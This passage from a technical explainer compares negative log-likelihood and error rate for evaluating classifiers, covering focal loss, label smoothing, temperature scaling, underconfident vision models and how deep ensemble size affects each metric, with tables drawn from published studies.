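Under focal loss with γ = 3, the gradient from an image with p = 0.9 is only 0.4% as large as it would be under NLL, while the gradient from an image with p = 0.1 is about 1.3 times as large. Training therefore does little to raise confidence that is already high. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the test NLL of a ResNet on CIFAR-10 stayed low to the end of training with focal loss but rose significantly with ordinary NLL. The focal-loss networks had a higher NLL on the images they classified correctly, but their NLL on the images they misclassified rose much less. Their last-layer weights also ended up smaller.

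Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, explain why training with focal loss helps calibration. They prove that focal loss is equivalent to raising the network's confidence with a fixed formula and then applying a proper loss. Training fits these raised probabilities to the data, so the network's own outputs are underconfident on the training images. On test images, where accuracy is lower, those outputs are closer to calibrated.

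Temperature scaling also reduces overconfidence, so it matters whether these losses still help once every network has its best temperature. *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, by Wang, Feng and Zhang, compared them on a 32-layer ResNet, averaging five runs. The comparison included an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the logits to the loss.

| Dataset | Training loss | Error rate | ECE before scaling | Fitted temperature | ECE after scaling |
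|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NLL | 9.5% | 6.43% | 2.51 | 0.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Label smoothing | 9.9% | 2.72% | 0.96 | 2.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | L1 penalty | 9.9% | 2.93% | 0.95 | 2.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Focal loss | 12.2% | 3.00% | 0.76 | 1.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | NLL | 35.4% | 19.53% | 2.19 | 1.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | Label smoothing | 36.3% | 2.27% | 1.04 | 1.37% |
| CIFAR-100 | L1 penalty | 36.9% | 8.07% | 1.24 | 3.92% |
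| CIFAR-100 | Focal loss | 39.6% | 2.34% | 0.97 | 2.14% |

Ordinary NLL training gave by far the worst ECE on both datasets before scaling and the best after it, although label smoothing was almost as good on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each alternative by its unscaled ECE on the test images, which favoured the alternatives before scaling. They conclude that overconfidence is harmless if it is corrected afterwards, and that suppressing it during training destroys information about which images are hard.

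ECE doesn't measure refinement, so these figures only partly support that conclusion. When Wang and colleagues replaced temperature scaling with histogram binning on CIFAR-10, the ECE after label smoothing fell to 0.94%, against 0.74% after NLL training. Most of the gap had come from miscalibration that a more flexible correction could remove. The experiment doesn't show which training loss gives the lowest calibrated NLL.

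Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021) give more direct evidence that label smoothing discards information in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement*. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct guess has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In one example, label smoothing improved the ECE from 4.80 to 3.93 but reduced this share from 90% to 78%. They found similar damage from many other methods that hold confidence down during training. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that most methods for improving confidence estimates make it harder to detect misclassified images.

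Singh and colleagues call their measure refinement, but it is narrower than refinement error. It uses only the top probability and compares each network's correct guesses with its own mistakes. A network that has eliminated its easy mistakes may score worse because the remaining ones are harder to detect.

In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found that label smoothing also encourages a network to treat all the wrong classes as equally unlikely, so its outputs contain less information about which other classes an image resembles. They tested this with distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained without label smoothing had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its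 student had a higher one, 0.91%.

Wang and colleagues also tried the opposite of focal loss, giving extra weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. This usually made ECE worse before temperature scaling, but after scaling it gave a better ECE than NLL training on both CIFAR datasets. Komisarenko and Kull instead changed the correction, combining temperature scaling with the confidence-raising formula from focal loss. This outperformed temperature scaling alone on three image datasets. Both results suggest that researchers should choose the training loss and the correction together, though neither has made ordinary NLL training obsolete.

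### From images to text

A language model is also a classifier. It reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its NLL is the average negative log of the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. Researchers often report perplexity, which is exp(NLL), but they usually care about the quality of a translation or an answer, which is not simply an error rate on the next token.

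Machine translation provided an early example of this disagreement. Müller and colleagues cite English-to-German results in which label smoothing raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 25.3 to 25.8. Perplexity worsened from 4.67 to 4.92, which corresponds to NLL rising from 1.54 to 1.59.

Müller and colleagues repeated the comparison at many temperatures. The model trained without label smoothing had the better NLL at every one, so calibration couldn't explain why NLL and BLEU disagreed. Raising that model's temperature improved its BLEU score slightly, but the model trained with label smoothing still scored higher. The model without label smoothing was only mildly overconfident, with a best temperature of 1.13 compared with 1.9 in a similar experiment on CIFAR-100, so label smoothing had little overconfidence to remove.

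*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports the closest parallel to Guo and colleagues' observation. Ni, Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary language model with 1 billion parameters on the same 1.5 billion tokens 64 times. Its NLL on new text eventually began to rise, but its results on multiple-choice tests kept improving.

On these tests, the model doesn't write an answer. Researchers compute the NLL of each option as a continuation of the question, and count the option with the lowest NLL as the model's choice. Only the differences between the options matter. The following made-up numbers show how both trends can occur together:

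| Question | Stage of training | NLL of correct option | NLL of wrong option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early | 30 | 32 | Right |
| 1 | Late | 36 | 41 | Right |
| 2 | Early | 31 | 30 | Wrong |
| 2 | Late | 37 | 39 | Right |

The probability of the correct option falls in both questions, but the probability of the wrong options falls more, so the score rises from one out of two to two out of two. Ni and colleagues found the same trend in their averages. After the model began to overfit, the NLL of both the correct and the wrong options rose, while the gap between them kept widening. This happened whether or not the training text resembled the test material.

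Ni and colleagues interpret the widening gap as a sign that the model is getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap alone is weak evidence for that, because larger logits tend to widen the gaps between options without changing which option comes first. The rising test scores are better evidence. Ni and colleagues suggest that the model becomes overconfident about certain stretches of text, which raises its average NLL without making its answers much worse. Measuring the NLL after temperature scaling would show how much of the increase comes from general overconfidence.

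Validation loss can also give a misleading ranking of finished models. Ni and colleagues trained models on low-, medium- and high-quality web text, each for 96 passes over 1 billion tokens. Models trained on better text had substantially better test scores, but the model trained on medium-quality text had the lowest validation NLL. Ni and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Another possible reason is that the validation text came from a different collection, which may have resembled the medium-quality text most closely.

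A disagreement between NLL on web text and accuracy on exam questions is harder to interpret than one on CIFAR-100. For an image classifier, both metrics use the same probabilities on the same images, so a reversal must come from how the model distributes those probabilities. A language model could improve on web text but not on exam questions, or the reverse, because what it learned helps with only one of them, even if it is perfectly calibrated on both.

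The models were also small and weak by current standards. In a related experiment with 1 billion tokens of text, the ordinary model scored 29% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test where guessing would give 25%. Heavy repetition eventually hurts accuracy too. With the same 1 billion tokens, ordinary models with 8 billion parameters did worse on the tests than models with 1 billion parameters. In Ni and colleagues' experiments on computer code, the ordinary model's validation loss also began rising early, and its test scores typically declined only later.

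## How often do the two metrics disagree on CIFAR and ImageNet?

Error rate and calibrated NLL rarely rank two image classifiers differently unless the classifiers' error rates are close. In the most detailed comparison of the two metrics (Ashukha et al., 2020), they ranked 15 of 128 pairs of methods differently on CIFAR-10. The error rates in each of those pairs differ by less than 0.3 percentage points.

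### Nine methods on the same networks

Ashukha and colleagues used four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: VGG16, ResNets with 110 and 164 layers, and a 28-layer Wide ResNet ten times the usual width. On ImageNet they used a 50-layer ResNet. These designs date from 2014 to 2016 and are far behind today's best, but the study reports both metrics for every method, along with the variation between repeated runs.

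They compared an ordinary network with eight methods that average several predictions into one:

| Method | Source of the averaged predictions |
|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Networks trained separately from different random starting weights |
| Snapshot ensemble | Copies saved during one long training run, each time the learning rate falls to near zero before jumping back up |
| Cyclical SGLD | Copies saved in similar cycles, with random noise added to the weight adjustments |
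| Fast geometric ensembling | Copies saved every few epochs late in a single training run |
| SWAG | Random draws from a normal distribution fitted to the weights that a network passes through late in training |
| Variational inference | Random draws from a distribution with a learned mean and variance for each weight |
| K-FAC Laplace | Random changes to a trained network's weights, larger where the training loss is less sensitive to them |
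| Dropout | One network with different parts randomly switched off each time |
| Single model | One ordinary network, with nothing to average |

Dropout appears only with VGG16 and the Wide ResNet. The ImageNet comparison omits dropout, SWAG and cyclical SGLD.

Both metrics depend on how many predictions are averaged, so the comparisons below use ten per image unless noted otherwise. The NLLs are calibrated using temperatures from test-time cross-validation.

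### Before and after temperature scaling

Across all these models, the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy was above 0.86 before temperature scaling and above 0.95 after. A linear fit on accuracy therefore accounts for at least 74% of the variation in log-likelihood before scaling and at least 90% after.

Such high correlations partly reflect how much the models differ in accuracy. For the eight methods tested with ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, the correlation between error rate and calibrated NLL is 0.94. It drops to 0.69 without deep ensembles and snapshot ensembles, the two most accurate methods. The remaining six differ little in accuracy, with error rates between 4.46% and 4.90%.

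Temperature scaling, with a single temperature per method, also moved deep ensembles to the top of the log-likelihood ranking on CIFAR-100 for VGG16 and the Wide ResNet. On the Wide ResNet, deep ensembles were already the most accurate method, with an error rate of 15.8% for 100 averaged predictions, compared with 16.1% for snapshot ensembles, the next best. The uncalibrated log-likelihood ranking for that network had therefore put a less accurate method first.

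VGG16 was the exception to the earlier finding that an ordinary network matches several Bayesian methods once calibrated. On CIFAR-10, a single VGG16 network had a calibrated NLL of 0.223, compared with 0.184 for variational inference and 0.201 for K-FAC Laplace. Dropout, at 0.224, was no better than the single network.

### What remains after calibration

The table shows the calibrated results for two of the networks on CIFAR-10. The number after each ± is the spread between repeated runs.

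| Method | VGG16 error (%) | VGG16 NLL | ResNet110 error (%) | ResNet110 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 4.57 ± 0.07 | 0.148 ± 0.003 | 3.63 ± 0.07 | 0.112 ± 0.002 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 5.00 ± 0.10 | 0.160 ± 0.001 | 4.16 ± 0.16 | 0.132 ± 0.002 |
| SWAG | 5.49 ± 0.12 | 0.171 ± 0.002 | 4.46 ± 0.12 | 0.139 ± 0.003 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 5.71 ± 0.06 | 0.176 ± 0.003 | 4.55 ± 0.13 | 0.138 ± 0.002 |
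| Fast geometric ensembling | 5.69 ± 0.16 | 0.178 ± 0.003 | 4.73 ± 0.10 | 0.137 ± 0.003 |
| Variational inference | 5.50 ± 0.10 | 0.184 ± 0.002 | 4.72 ± 0.13 | 0.144 ± 0.001 |
| K-FAC Laplace | 5.82 ± 0.19 | 0.201 ± 0.007 | 4.90 ± 0.14 | 0.153 ± 0.005 |
| Single model | 5.83 ± 0.11 | 0.223 ± 0.002 | 4.69 ± 0.11 | 0.150 ± 0.003 |
| Dropout | 5.82 ± 0.06 | 0.224 ± 0.004 | – | – |

With ResNet110, fast geometric ensembling has a slightly higher error than a single model (4.73% compared with 4.69%) but a lower NLL (0.137 compared with 0.150). The difference in error is four images in 10,000, well within the spread of either method, so the two are effectively tied on error. The difference in NLL is about four times the spread.

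The two metrics also disagree on VGG16, though the evidence is weaker. Variational inference has a lower error rate than fast geometric ensembling (5.50% versus 5.69%) but a higher NLL (0.184 versus 0.178). The error gap of 0.19 points is only slightly larger than the spread of 0.16 for fast geometric ensembling, while the NLL gap is two to three times the spreads in NLL.

Sometimes the methods differ clearly in error rate but barely in NLL. The largest error gap among the 15 reversals occurs with ResNet110, where SWAG's error rate is 0.27 points lower than that of fast geometric ensembling. That gap is more than twice either method's spread, but their NLLs differ by only 0.002.

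The 128 pairs come from comparing every two methods on the same network, for all four networks on CIFAR-10. Sorting them by the size of the error gap shows where the metrics disagree:

| Difference in error rate | Pairs | Opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.3 points | 53 | 15 |
| 0.3 points or more | 75 | 0 |

Four of the 53 close pairs are tied on one metric at the published precision. Some of the 15 reversals are probably due to chance, since many of the gaps are smaller than the spread between runs.

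Chance probably doesn't explain all 15 reversals, because fast geometric ensembling is in ten of them. In nine of those ten, it has the higher error rate and the lower NLL, and this happens on all four networks. One possible reason is that the copies of the network it saves are similar enough to agree on most labels but differ in confidence on ambiguous images. Averaging them would then reduce confidence where it is least justified, without changing many answers. Rescaling with a single temperature can't do this, because it applies the same rule to every image.

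Deep ensembles have the lowest error rate and the lowest NLL on all four networks, so either metric is enough to choose the best method.

Reversals can also occur between different networks. A deep ensemble of ten VGG16 networks has an error rate of 4.57% and an NLL of 0.148. Fast geometric ensembling with ResNet110 has a higher error rate, 4.73%, but a lower NLL, 0.137. The NLL gap is more than three times the spread of either method.

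On CIFAR-100, the clearest disagreement is with the Wide ResNet. Variational inference and a single model have almost identical error rates, 19.28% and 19.31%, but their calibrated NLLs are 0.727 and 0.797. The typical probability of the correct class is therefore 0.48 for variational inference and 0.45 for the single model. With VGG16, by contrast, error rate and NLL give the same ranking for seven methods: deep ensembles, SWAG, cyclical SGLD, fast geometric ensembling, variational inference, the single model and dropout.

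### The same comparison on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the two metrics rank all six methods identically:

| Method with ResNet50 | Error rate | Calibrated NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 20.90% | 0.805 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 21.75% | 0.843 |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 23.56% | 0.916 |
| Variational inference | 23.77% | 0.923 |
| Single model | 23.86% | 0.938 |
| K-FAC Laplace | 23.93% | 0.939 |

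The order is also the same for both metrics with five averaged predictions. With 50, the orders differ only because K-FAC Laplace and the single model tie on error at 23.86%, while K-FAC Laplace has a slightly lower NLL.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from six methods on one network design. The bottom four methods are within 0.4 points of each other on error, so their order could easily have been different. Even where the rankings agree, NLL separates some methods more clearly than error rate does. Variational inference beats the single model by 0.09 points on error, less than half the single model's spread of 0.20. On NLL, it beats the single model by 0.015, which is 2.5 times the single model's spread on that metric.

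The single model and the deep ensemble differ in NLL by about 0.045 for each percentage point of difference in error. This ratio gives a rough way to judge whether two ImageNet models differ in NLL by more than their accuracies would predict.

### Surveys of many architectures

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) covered a much wider range of designs, with 180 models from 16 families in its full collection. These include vision transformers (ViT), which divide an image into patches and process them as a language model processes words, and MLP-Mixer, which also works on patches but uses simpler layers. Others are ResNets first trained on hundreds of millions of extra images, or on social media photographs and their hashtags. The researchers fitted each temperature on 10,000 ImageNet validation images and scored the models on the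 other 40,000.

They describe NLL, Brier score and error rate as "all highly correlated". To see what NLL adds, they fitted a straight line predicting temperature-scaled NLL from error rate, then plotted each model's residual from the line. On ImageNet, the residuals run from roughly −0.05 to 0.10, while the NLLs span about 1. At 0.045 of NLL per percentage point of error, a difference of 0.1 between two models' residuals corresponds to about two points of error. The two metrics could therefore rank models from different families in opposite orders even when the models' error rates are two points apart, a much larger gap than in any of the CIFAR-10 reversals.

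That estimate is probably too high. The relationship between error and NLL is curved, as in the earlier model with normally distributed logits, so a straight line fits badly at the ends of the range. Some of the largest residuals may come from models with unusually high or low error rates rather than unusual confidence.

Minderer and colleagues also found that within most families, larger models had lower error rates but a higher ECE, even after temperature scaling. Error rate and NLL can still rank these models the same way, because NLL also includes refinement error, which can improve by far more than calibration gets worse.

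The largest survey is *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). It used a public library of 117,702 small convolutional networks, made by training each of 39,234 designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet with 120 classes and 16×16-pixel images. The study compared rankings with Kendall's coefficient, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. The coefficient is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. By the same formula, the 128 CIFAR-10 pairs from Ashukha and colleagues give (109 − 15)/128 = 0.73 for error rate and calibrated NLL.

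On CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues found almost no correlation between the networks' ECE before temperature scaling and their ECE after it. They found much the same on the other two datasets and with 11 vision transformers. A network that looks well calibrated before scaling is therefore no more likely than another to be well calibrated afterwards.

This coefficient is limited evidence about NLL for two reasons. First, it is for ECE, which ignores refinement error. If networks differ mostly in refinement, their NLL ranking can persist after scaling even when their ECE ranking doesn't. Second, ECE values after scaling are small, so estimation error can easily reorder them. Tao and colleagues found that, for the same networks and images, scaled ECE computed with 500 bins barely correlated with scaled ECE computed with 100.

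They also found that the relationship between accuracy and calibration depends on which networks are compared. Among networks with more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones tended to have a lower ECE, but this pattern did not hold across all the networks. Designs that were well calibrated on CIFAR-10 also did not tend to be well calibrated on CIFAR-100, even though the two datasets contain similar small photographs. You therefore can't reliably predict from a network's architecture whether its uncalibrated NLL will be higher than expected for its accuracy.

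### Underconfident models

In earlier sections, most of the reversals before scaling came from overconfidence. Many recent vision models are underconfident, which can also give the more accurate model a worse NLL.

Suppose one two-class model is right 90% of the time but always predicts with 0.70 confidence, while another is right 85% of the time and always predicts with 0.85 confidence. The first model's NLL is 0.9 × 0.357 + 0.1 × 1.204 = 0.441, and the second's is 0.423. The more accurate model has the higher NLL, although it never makes a confident mistake. Applying a temperature of 0.39 to the first model raises its confidence to 0.90 and lowers its NLL to 0.325. Extreme underconfidence raises NLL less than extreme overconfidence does, because it only brings the NLL close to that of a uniform guess.

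The usual ECE doesn't distinguish the two faults, because it takes the absolute value of each gap. *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* therefore uses a signed version, as *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022) explains in comparing convolutional networks with transformers on ImageNet:

signed ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · (accₘ − confₘ)

This sum always equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, regardless of the bins. Its sign shows whether the model is underconfident (positive) or overconfident (negative) on average, but overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others.

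Label smoothing is one known cause of underconfidence. In the 2021 survey by Minderer and colleagues, most models were slightly overconfident on ImageNet. The exception, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was strongly underconfident until temperature scaling corrected it. It was the only model family in the main comparison trained with label smoothing.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that recent models often make underconfident predictions, unlike the older networks that Guo and colleagues studied. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that uses design ideas from transformers, had a higher calibration error than vision transformers on ordinary test images, but temperature scaling largely removed this error. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), four versions of ConvNeXt had an ECE of 12.5% to 18.8% before correction and below 1% after the most effective corrections.

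Findings differ between studies. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found ConvNeXt better calibrated than a vision transformer on ImageNet when both were trained on labelled images. It also contradicts Minderer and colleagues' suggestion that architecture is a major influence on calibration, and points to training data and objectives instead. These results don't necessarily conflict, because models with the same name can be trained differently.

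These findings about recent models are all based on ECE, so they don't show how error rate and NLL rank the models. *h-calibration* (2025) reports NLL before and after correction for four ImageNet networks. PNASNet-5 is a convolutional network found by an automated design search, and Swin is a transformer.

| Network | NLL before correction | Lowest NLL after correction |
|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-5 Large | 0.802 | 0.655 |
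| Swin | 0.824 | 0.717 |
| DenseNet 161 | 0.944 | 0.889 |
| ResNet 152 | 0.989 | 0.925 |

The last column shows the best result from about twenty corrections, some of them more flexible than scaling by a single temperature. Correction helped the two newer networks most but left the order unchanged. It increased PNASNet-5's lead over Swin from 0.02 to 0.06.

The two older networks rank in the opposite order in Guo and colleagues' results, where ResNet 152 had a lower NLL than DenseNet 161 both before and after scaling. The most likely explanation is that the two studies used different trained copies of the networks. If so, the choice of copy affected NLL more than the difference between the two designs did.

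Recalibration still helps current vision models. The smaller vision collections in *CalArena* include ConvNeXt and several transformers alongside older networks. On average, more than four in five of the recalibrated versions in these collections matched or beat the original predictions on Brier score.

Fitting a temperature to an underconfident model can also fail to improve its NLL on test images. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) tested networks trained with label smoothing on brain scans. The fitted temperatures were between 0.58 and 0.68, so scaling raised the networks' confidence. ECE on the test scans improved in eight of nine runs, for example from 0.062 to 0.031 for a large vision transformer, but NLL either stayed the same or got slightly worse. The networks had been 98% to 99% accurate on the scans used to fit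 the temperature, and the test scans were harder. The extra confidence was justified for most of the test scans but increased the loss on the misclassified ones. Comparing calibrated NLLs can therefore mislead if the images used for fitting are easier than the test images.

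## How does averaging more predictions change each metric?

Averaging more predictions lowers the expected NLL if the predictions come from the same random process, such as training one network design from different starting weights. The error rate usually falls too, but this isn't guaranteed. Some methods also improve faster than others as more predictions are averaged, so the number of predictions can determine which method scores better and whether the two metrics agree.

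### Two networks and one photograph

Suppose two networks classify a photograph of a cat as either "cat" or "dog". One gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.3. Their negative log-likelihoods are 0.105 and 1.204, which average 0.655. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives 0.6, which has a lower negative log-likelihood of 0.511.

The averaged prediction has a lower loss than its members have on average, unless they all give the correct class the same probability. This is because −ln p is convex. Its graph curves upward, so its value halfway between two probabilities is below the average of its values at those probabilities. Jensen's inequality extends this to averages of any number of probabilities. The averaged prediction's loss is not necessarily lower than that of the best member, which is 0.105 here.

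Averaging changes the error rate only if it changes which class has the highest probability. In this example, the networks have an average error of one half, and the averaged prediction has an error of zero. But if the less confident network had given "cat" a probability of only 0.05, the average would be 0.475 and the averaged prediction would be "dog". The error would then rise from an average of one half to one, while the loss would still fall from an average of 1.55 to 0.74.

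Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) show in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that the gain in Brier score equals the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. If two members choosing between "cat" and "dog" give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the gain is 0.18 whichever animal the photograph shows. The gain in NLL depends on the correct answer as well as on how much the members disagree.

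### Does one more member always help?

Jensen's inequality compares an ensemble with its individual members, but it doesn't directly compare six members with five. In *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, Mattei and Garreau (2023) make that comparison through a short proof of a theorem they trace to Marshall and Proschan (1965). The average of six predictions is also the average of the six five-member ensembles formed by leaving out one member at a time. If the loss is convex, the full ensemble's loss is therefore no higher than the average loss of the smaller ones. If the members are also interchangeable, the smaller ensembles all have the same expected loss, so six members do at least as well as five in expectation.

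The theorem requires the members to be interchangeable. Adding an exact copy of one member to an ensemble of two increases the expected loss, because that member then has two thirds of the weight. The theorem also doesn't cover boosting, which trains each new model to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

Error rate isn't convex, and Mattei and Garreau prove a weaker result for it, under extra technical conditions. Once an ensemble is large enough, adding members reduces the expected error on images that an infinitely large ensemble would classify correctly, but increases it on images that such an ensemble would get wrong.

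The overall error rate can therefore fall and then rise. Suppose there are two classes, and every network gives its answer a probability of 0.9. On 80% of the images, each network has a 90% chance of being right. On the other 20%, it has only a 30% chance. If the networks make their mistakes independently, the results are as follows:

| Networks averaged | Error rate | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0% | 0.59 |
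| 3 | 17.9% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 17.4% | 0.41 |
| 15 | 19.0% | 0.39 |
| Unlimited | 20.0% | 0.37 |

An ensemble of three or five networks corrects most of the mistakes on the easy images and still gets some hard images right by chance. In a larger ensemble, the averaged probability of the correct class on the hard images settles at 0.34, so the ensemble always gets them wrong. Its NLL on those images is still lower than that of a single network that is often wrong with a confidence of 0.9.

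Mattei and Garreau found a similar contrast in a small network that distinguishes melanomas from benign skin growths. They averaged its predictions under dropout and repeated the experiment 500 times. Overall accuracy had no clear trend as they averaged more predictions. Accuracy rose on the images that a very large ensemble classified correctly and fell on the rest, while the NLL fell on both groups.

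### How fast the NLL falls

Lobacheva and colleagues derived how quickly NLL approaches its limit. For one image, let μ be the mean probability that networks of a given kind assign to the correct class, and σ² the variance of that probability from one network to another. The average over n independent networks, p̄, also has mean μ, but its variance is only σ²/n. Close to μ,

−ln p̄ ≈ −ln μ − (p̄ − μ)/μ + (p̄ − μ)²/(2μ²)

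The middle term averages to zero, because p̄ is equally far above and below μ on average. The expected value of (p̄ − μ)² is the variance, σ²/n. Hence

expected NLL with n networks ≈ −ln μ + σ²/(2nμ²)

The first part is the NLL of an infinitely large ensemble, and the second shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The omitted terms shrink as 1/n² if the networks' probabilities for the correct class stay above some positive minimum.

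With a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.04, the limit is −ln 0.6 = 0.511 and the second part is 0.056/n:

| Networks averaged | Approximate NLL |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.539 |
| 5 | 0.522 |
| 10 | 0.516 |
| 50 | 0.512 |
| Unlimited | 0.511 |

Adding a second network gives half of the improvement possible from averaging, and averaging five networks gives 80%. The approximation is fairly good even for one network. For example, if each network is equally likely to assign the correct class a probability of 0.4 or 0.8, the mean and variance are the same as in the table, and the exact NLL for a single network is 0.570.

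By the same formula, if the mean were 0.2 instead of 0.6, with the same variance, the total gain would be 0.5, nine times as large. Most of the improvement in NLL therefore comes from images to which the networks give low and inconsistent probabilities. Many of these images are still misclassified after averaging, so the gain on them doesn't change the error rate.

Lobacheva and colleagues found that the formula c + b·nᵃ closely matched the NLL of ensembles of n networks, starting from n = 1, for VGG and Wide ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The fitted exponent a was slightly above −1, so the gap between the NLL and its limit c shrank a little more slowly than 1/n. They also used the formula to predict the calibrated NLL of large ensembles from only six trained networks, with errors ten to a hundred times smaller than the NLL itself.

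This result depends on whether temperature scaling comes before or after averaging. Scaling each network's probabilities by a fixed temperature first just produces new predictions, so the derivation still applies. Scaling the average instead makes the loss a non-convex function of the averaged probabilities, so the guarantee no longer holds. Lobacheva and colleagues found that the NLL rose as they added networks when they applied a high enough fixed temperature after averaging.

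### Up to 50 networks on ImageNet

Ashukha and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet50 on ImageNet and measured deep ensembles of different sizes:

| Networks averaged | Error rate | Calibrated NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.79% | 0.935 |
| 5 | 21.19% | 0.823 |
| 10 | 20.90% | 0.805 |
| 50 | 20.63% | 0.788 |

Both metrics improve quickly and then level off. The first five networks account for 82% of the total fall in error rate and 76% of the fall in NLL. Going from 10 networks to 50 takes five times as much computation per prediction and classifies only about 135 more of the 50,000 images correctly.

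If n is the number of networks, a curve of the form c + b/n through the first and last NLLs gives 0.815 for five networks and 0.800 for ten, slightly below the measured values. A curve with an exponent of about −0.8 instead of −1 matches all four values to within 0.001.

### When the count decides whether the metrics agree

Averaging helps some methods much more than others because their individual predictions are worse and differ more from one another. On CIFAR-100, Ashukha and colleagues compared an ordinary Wide ResNet with variational inference, which draws random weights for each prediction.

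| Method | Predictions averaged | Error rate | Calibrated NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 19.31% | 0.797 |
| Variational inference | 1 | 24.38% | 1.004 |
| Variational inference | 5 | 20.17% | 0.767 |
| Variational inference | 10 | 19.28% | 0.727 |
| Variational inference | 100 | 18.74% | 0.685 |

Variational inference has a higher error rate and NLL than the ordinary network when it uses one prediction, but lower values of both when it averages 100. With five predictions, it makes 86 more mistakes than the ordinary network on the 10,000 test images but has a lower NLL. Neither of these differences looks like chance, since the gap in error rate is almost six times the spread between repeated runs of variational inference, and the gap in NLL is three times the spread between runs of the ordinary network.

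This 0.86-point gap is also much wider than those in the CIFAR-10 reversals with ten predictions, which were all below 0.3 points. As with fast geometric ensembling, averaging probably reduces confidence mainly on ambiguous images, while each draw still makes more mistakes than the ordinary network. Researchers who reported only the results for five predictions could recommend either method, depending on the metric.

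### The deep ensemble equivalent

An NLL of 0.727 is hard to interpret on its own, so Ashukha and colleagues express each result as a number of independently trained networks. A method's deep ensemble equivalent is the size of the smallest deep ensemble whose calibrated log-likelihood is at least as good, with linear interpolation between whole numbers. A score of 3 means the method does as well as an ensemble of three independently trained networks, however many predictions it averages.

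The table gives the scores for 100 averaged predictions on the two CIFAR datasets and 50 on ImageNet.

| Method | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | 33.8 | 20.0 | 4.2 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 10.5 | 18.8 | – |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 5.8 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| SWAG | 4.6 | 6.0 | – |
| Variational inference | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| K-FAC Laplace | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
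| Dropout | 1.1 | 1.5 | – |

The jumps in learning rate let snapshot ensembles and cyclical SGLD reach quite different solutions, while the other methods in the table stay near one solution. Ashukha and colleagues think this difference explains why those two score highest. Predictions from one region of weights tend to share the same mistakes, so averaging more of them soon stops helping. The low score for snapshot ensembles on ImageNet may be due to poorly chosen training settings.

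Here too, the ranking of methods can change with the number of predictions averaged. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, SWAG scores 1.3 with five predictions and snapshot ensembles score 1.0. With ten predictions, the scores are 1.5 and 2.0. The ranking by error rate also reverses. SWAG has a lower error rate than snapshot ensembles with five predictions (4.56% against 4.85%) but a higher one with ten (4.46% against 4.16%).

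Deep ensembles require training every network from scratch. On the CIFAR datasets, methods that save several snapshots of a network from one training run typically matched deep ensembles with half to a fifth as many training epochs. But they had to average more snapshots, so prediction could take up to 25 times as much computation. The comparison also depends on how well the researchers trained the deep ensemble. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, about 70 snapshots matched 100 separately trained networks, and Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the separately trained networks needed longer training.

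### Averaging over crops of the same image

Test-time augmentation averages a network's predictions over randomly cropped or flipped copies of an image, so it doesn't require training more networks. It can also be combined with an ensemble by giving each member a different copy, which takes no more predictions than the ensemble alone.

On ImageNet, random crops make deep ensembles more accurate but worsen their calibration. The table therefore gives Ashukha and colleagues' results after refitting the temperature and compares them with results from the usual central crop.

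| Method | Predictions averaged | Error, central crop | Error, random crops | NLL, central crop | NLL, random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 10 | 23.86% | 21.60% | 0.938 | 0.851 |
| One network | 50 | 23.86% | 21.06% | 0.938 | 0.805 |
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 20.90% | 20.16% | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Deep ensemble | 50 | 20.63% | 19.39% | 0.788 | 0.739 |

A single network with 50 random crops has the same NLL as ten networks with a central crop, and its error rate is only 0.16 points higher. Comparisons between a new ensemble method and a single network should probably include this alternative, since it requires training only one network.

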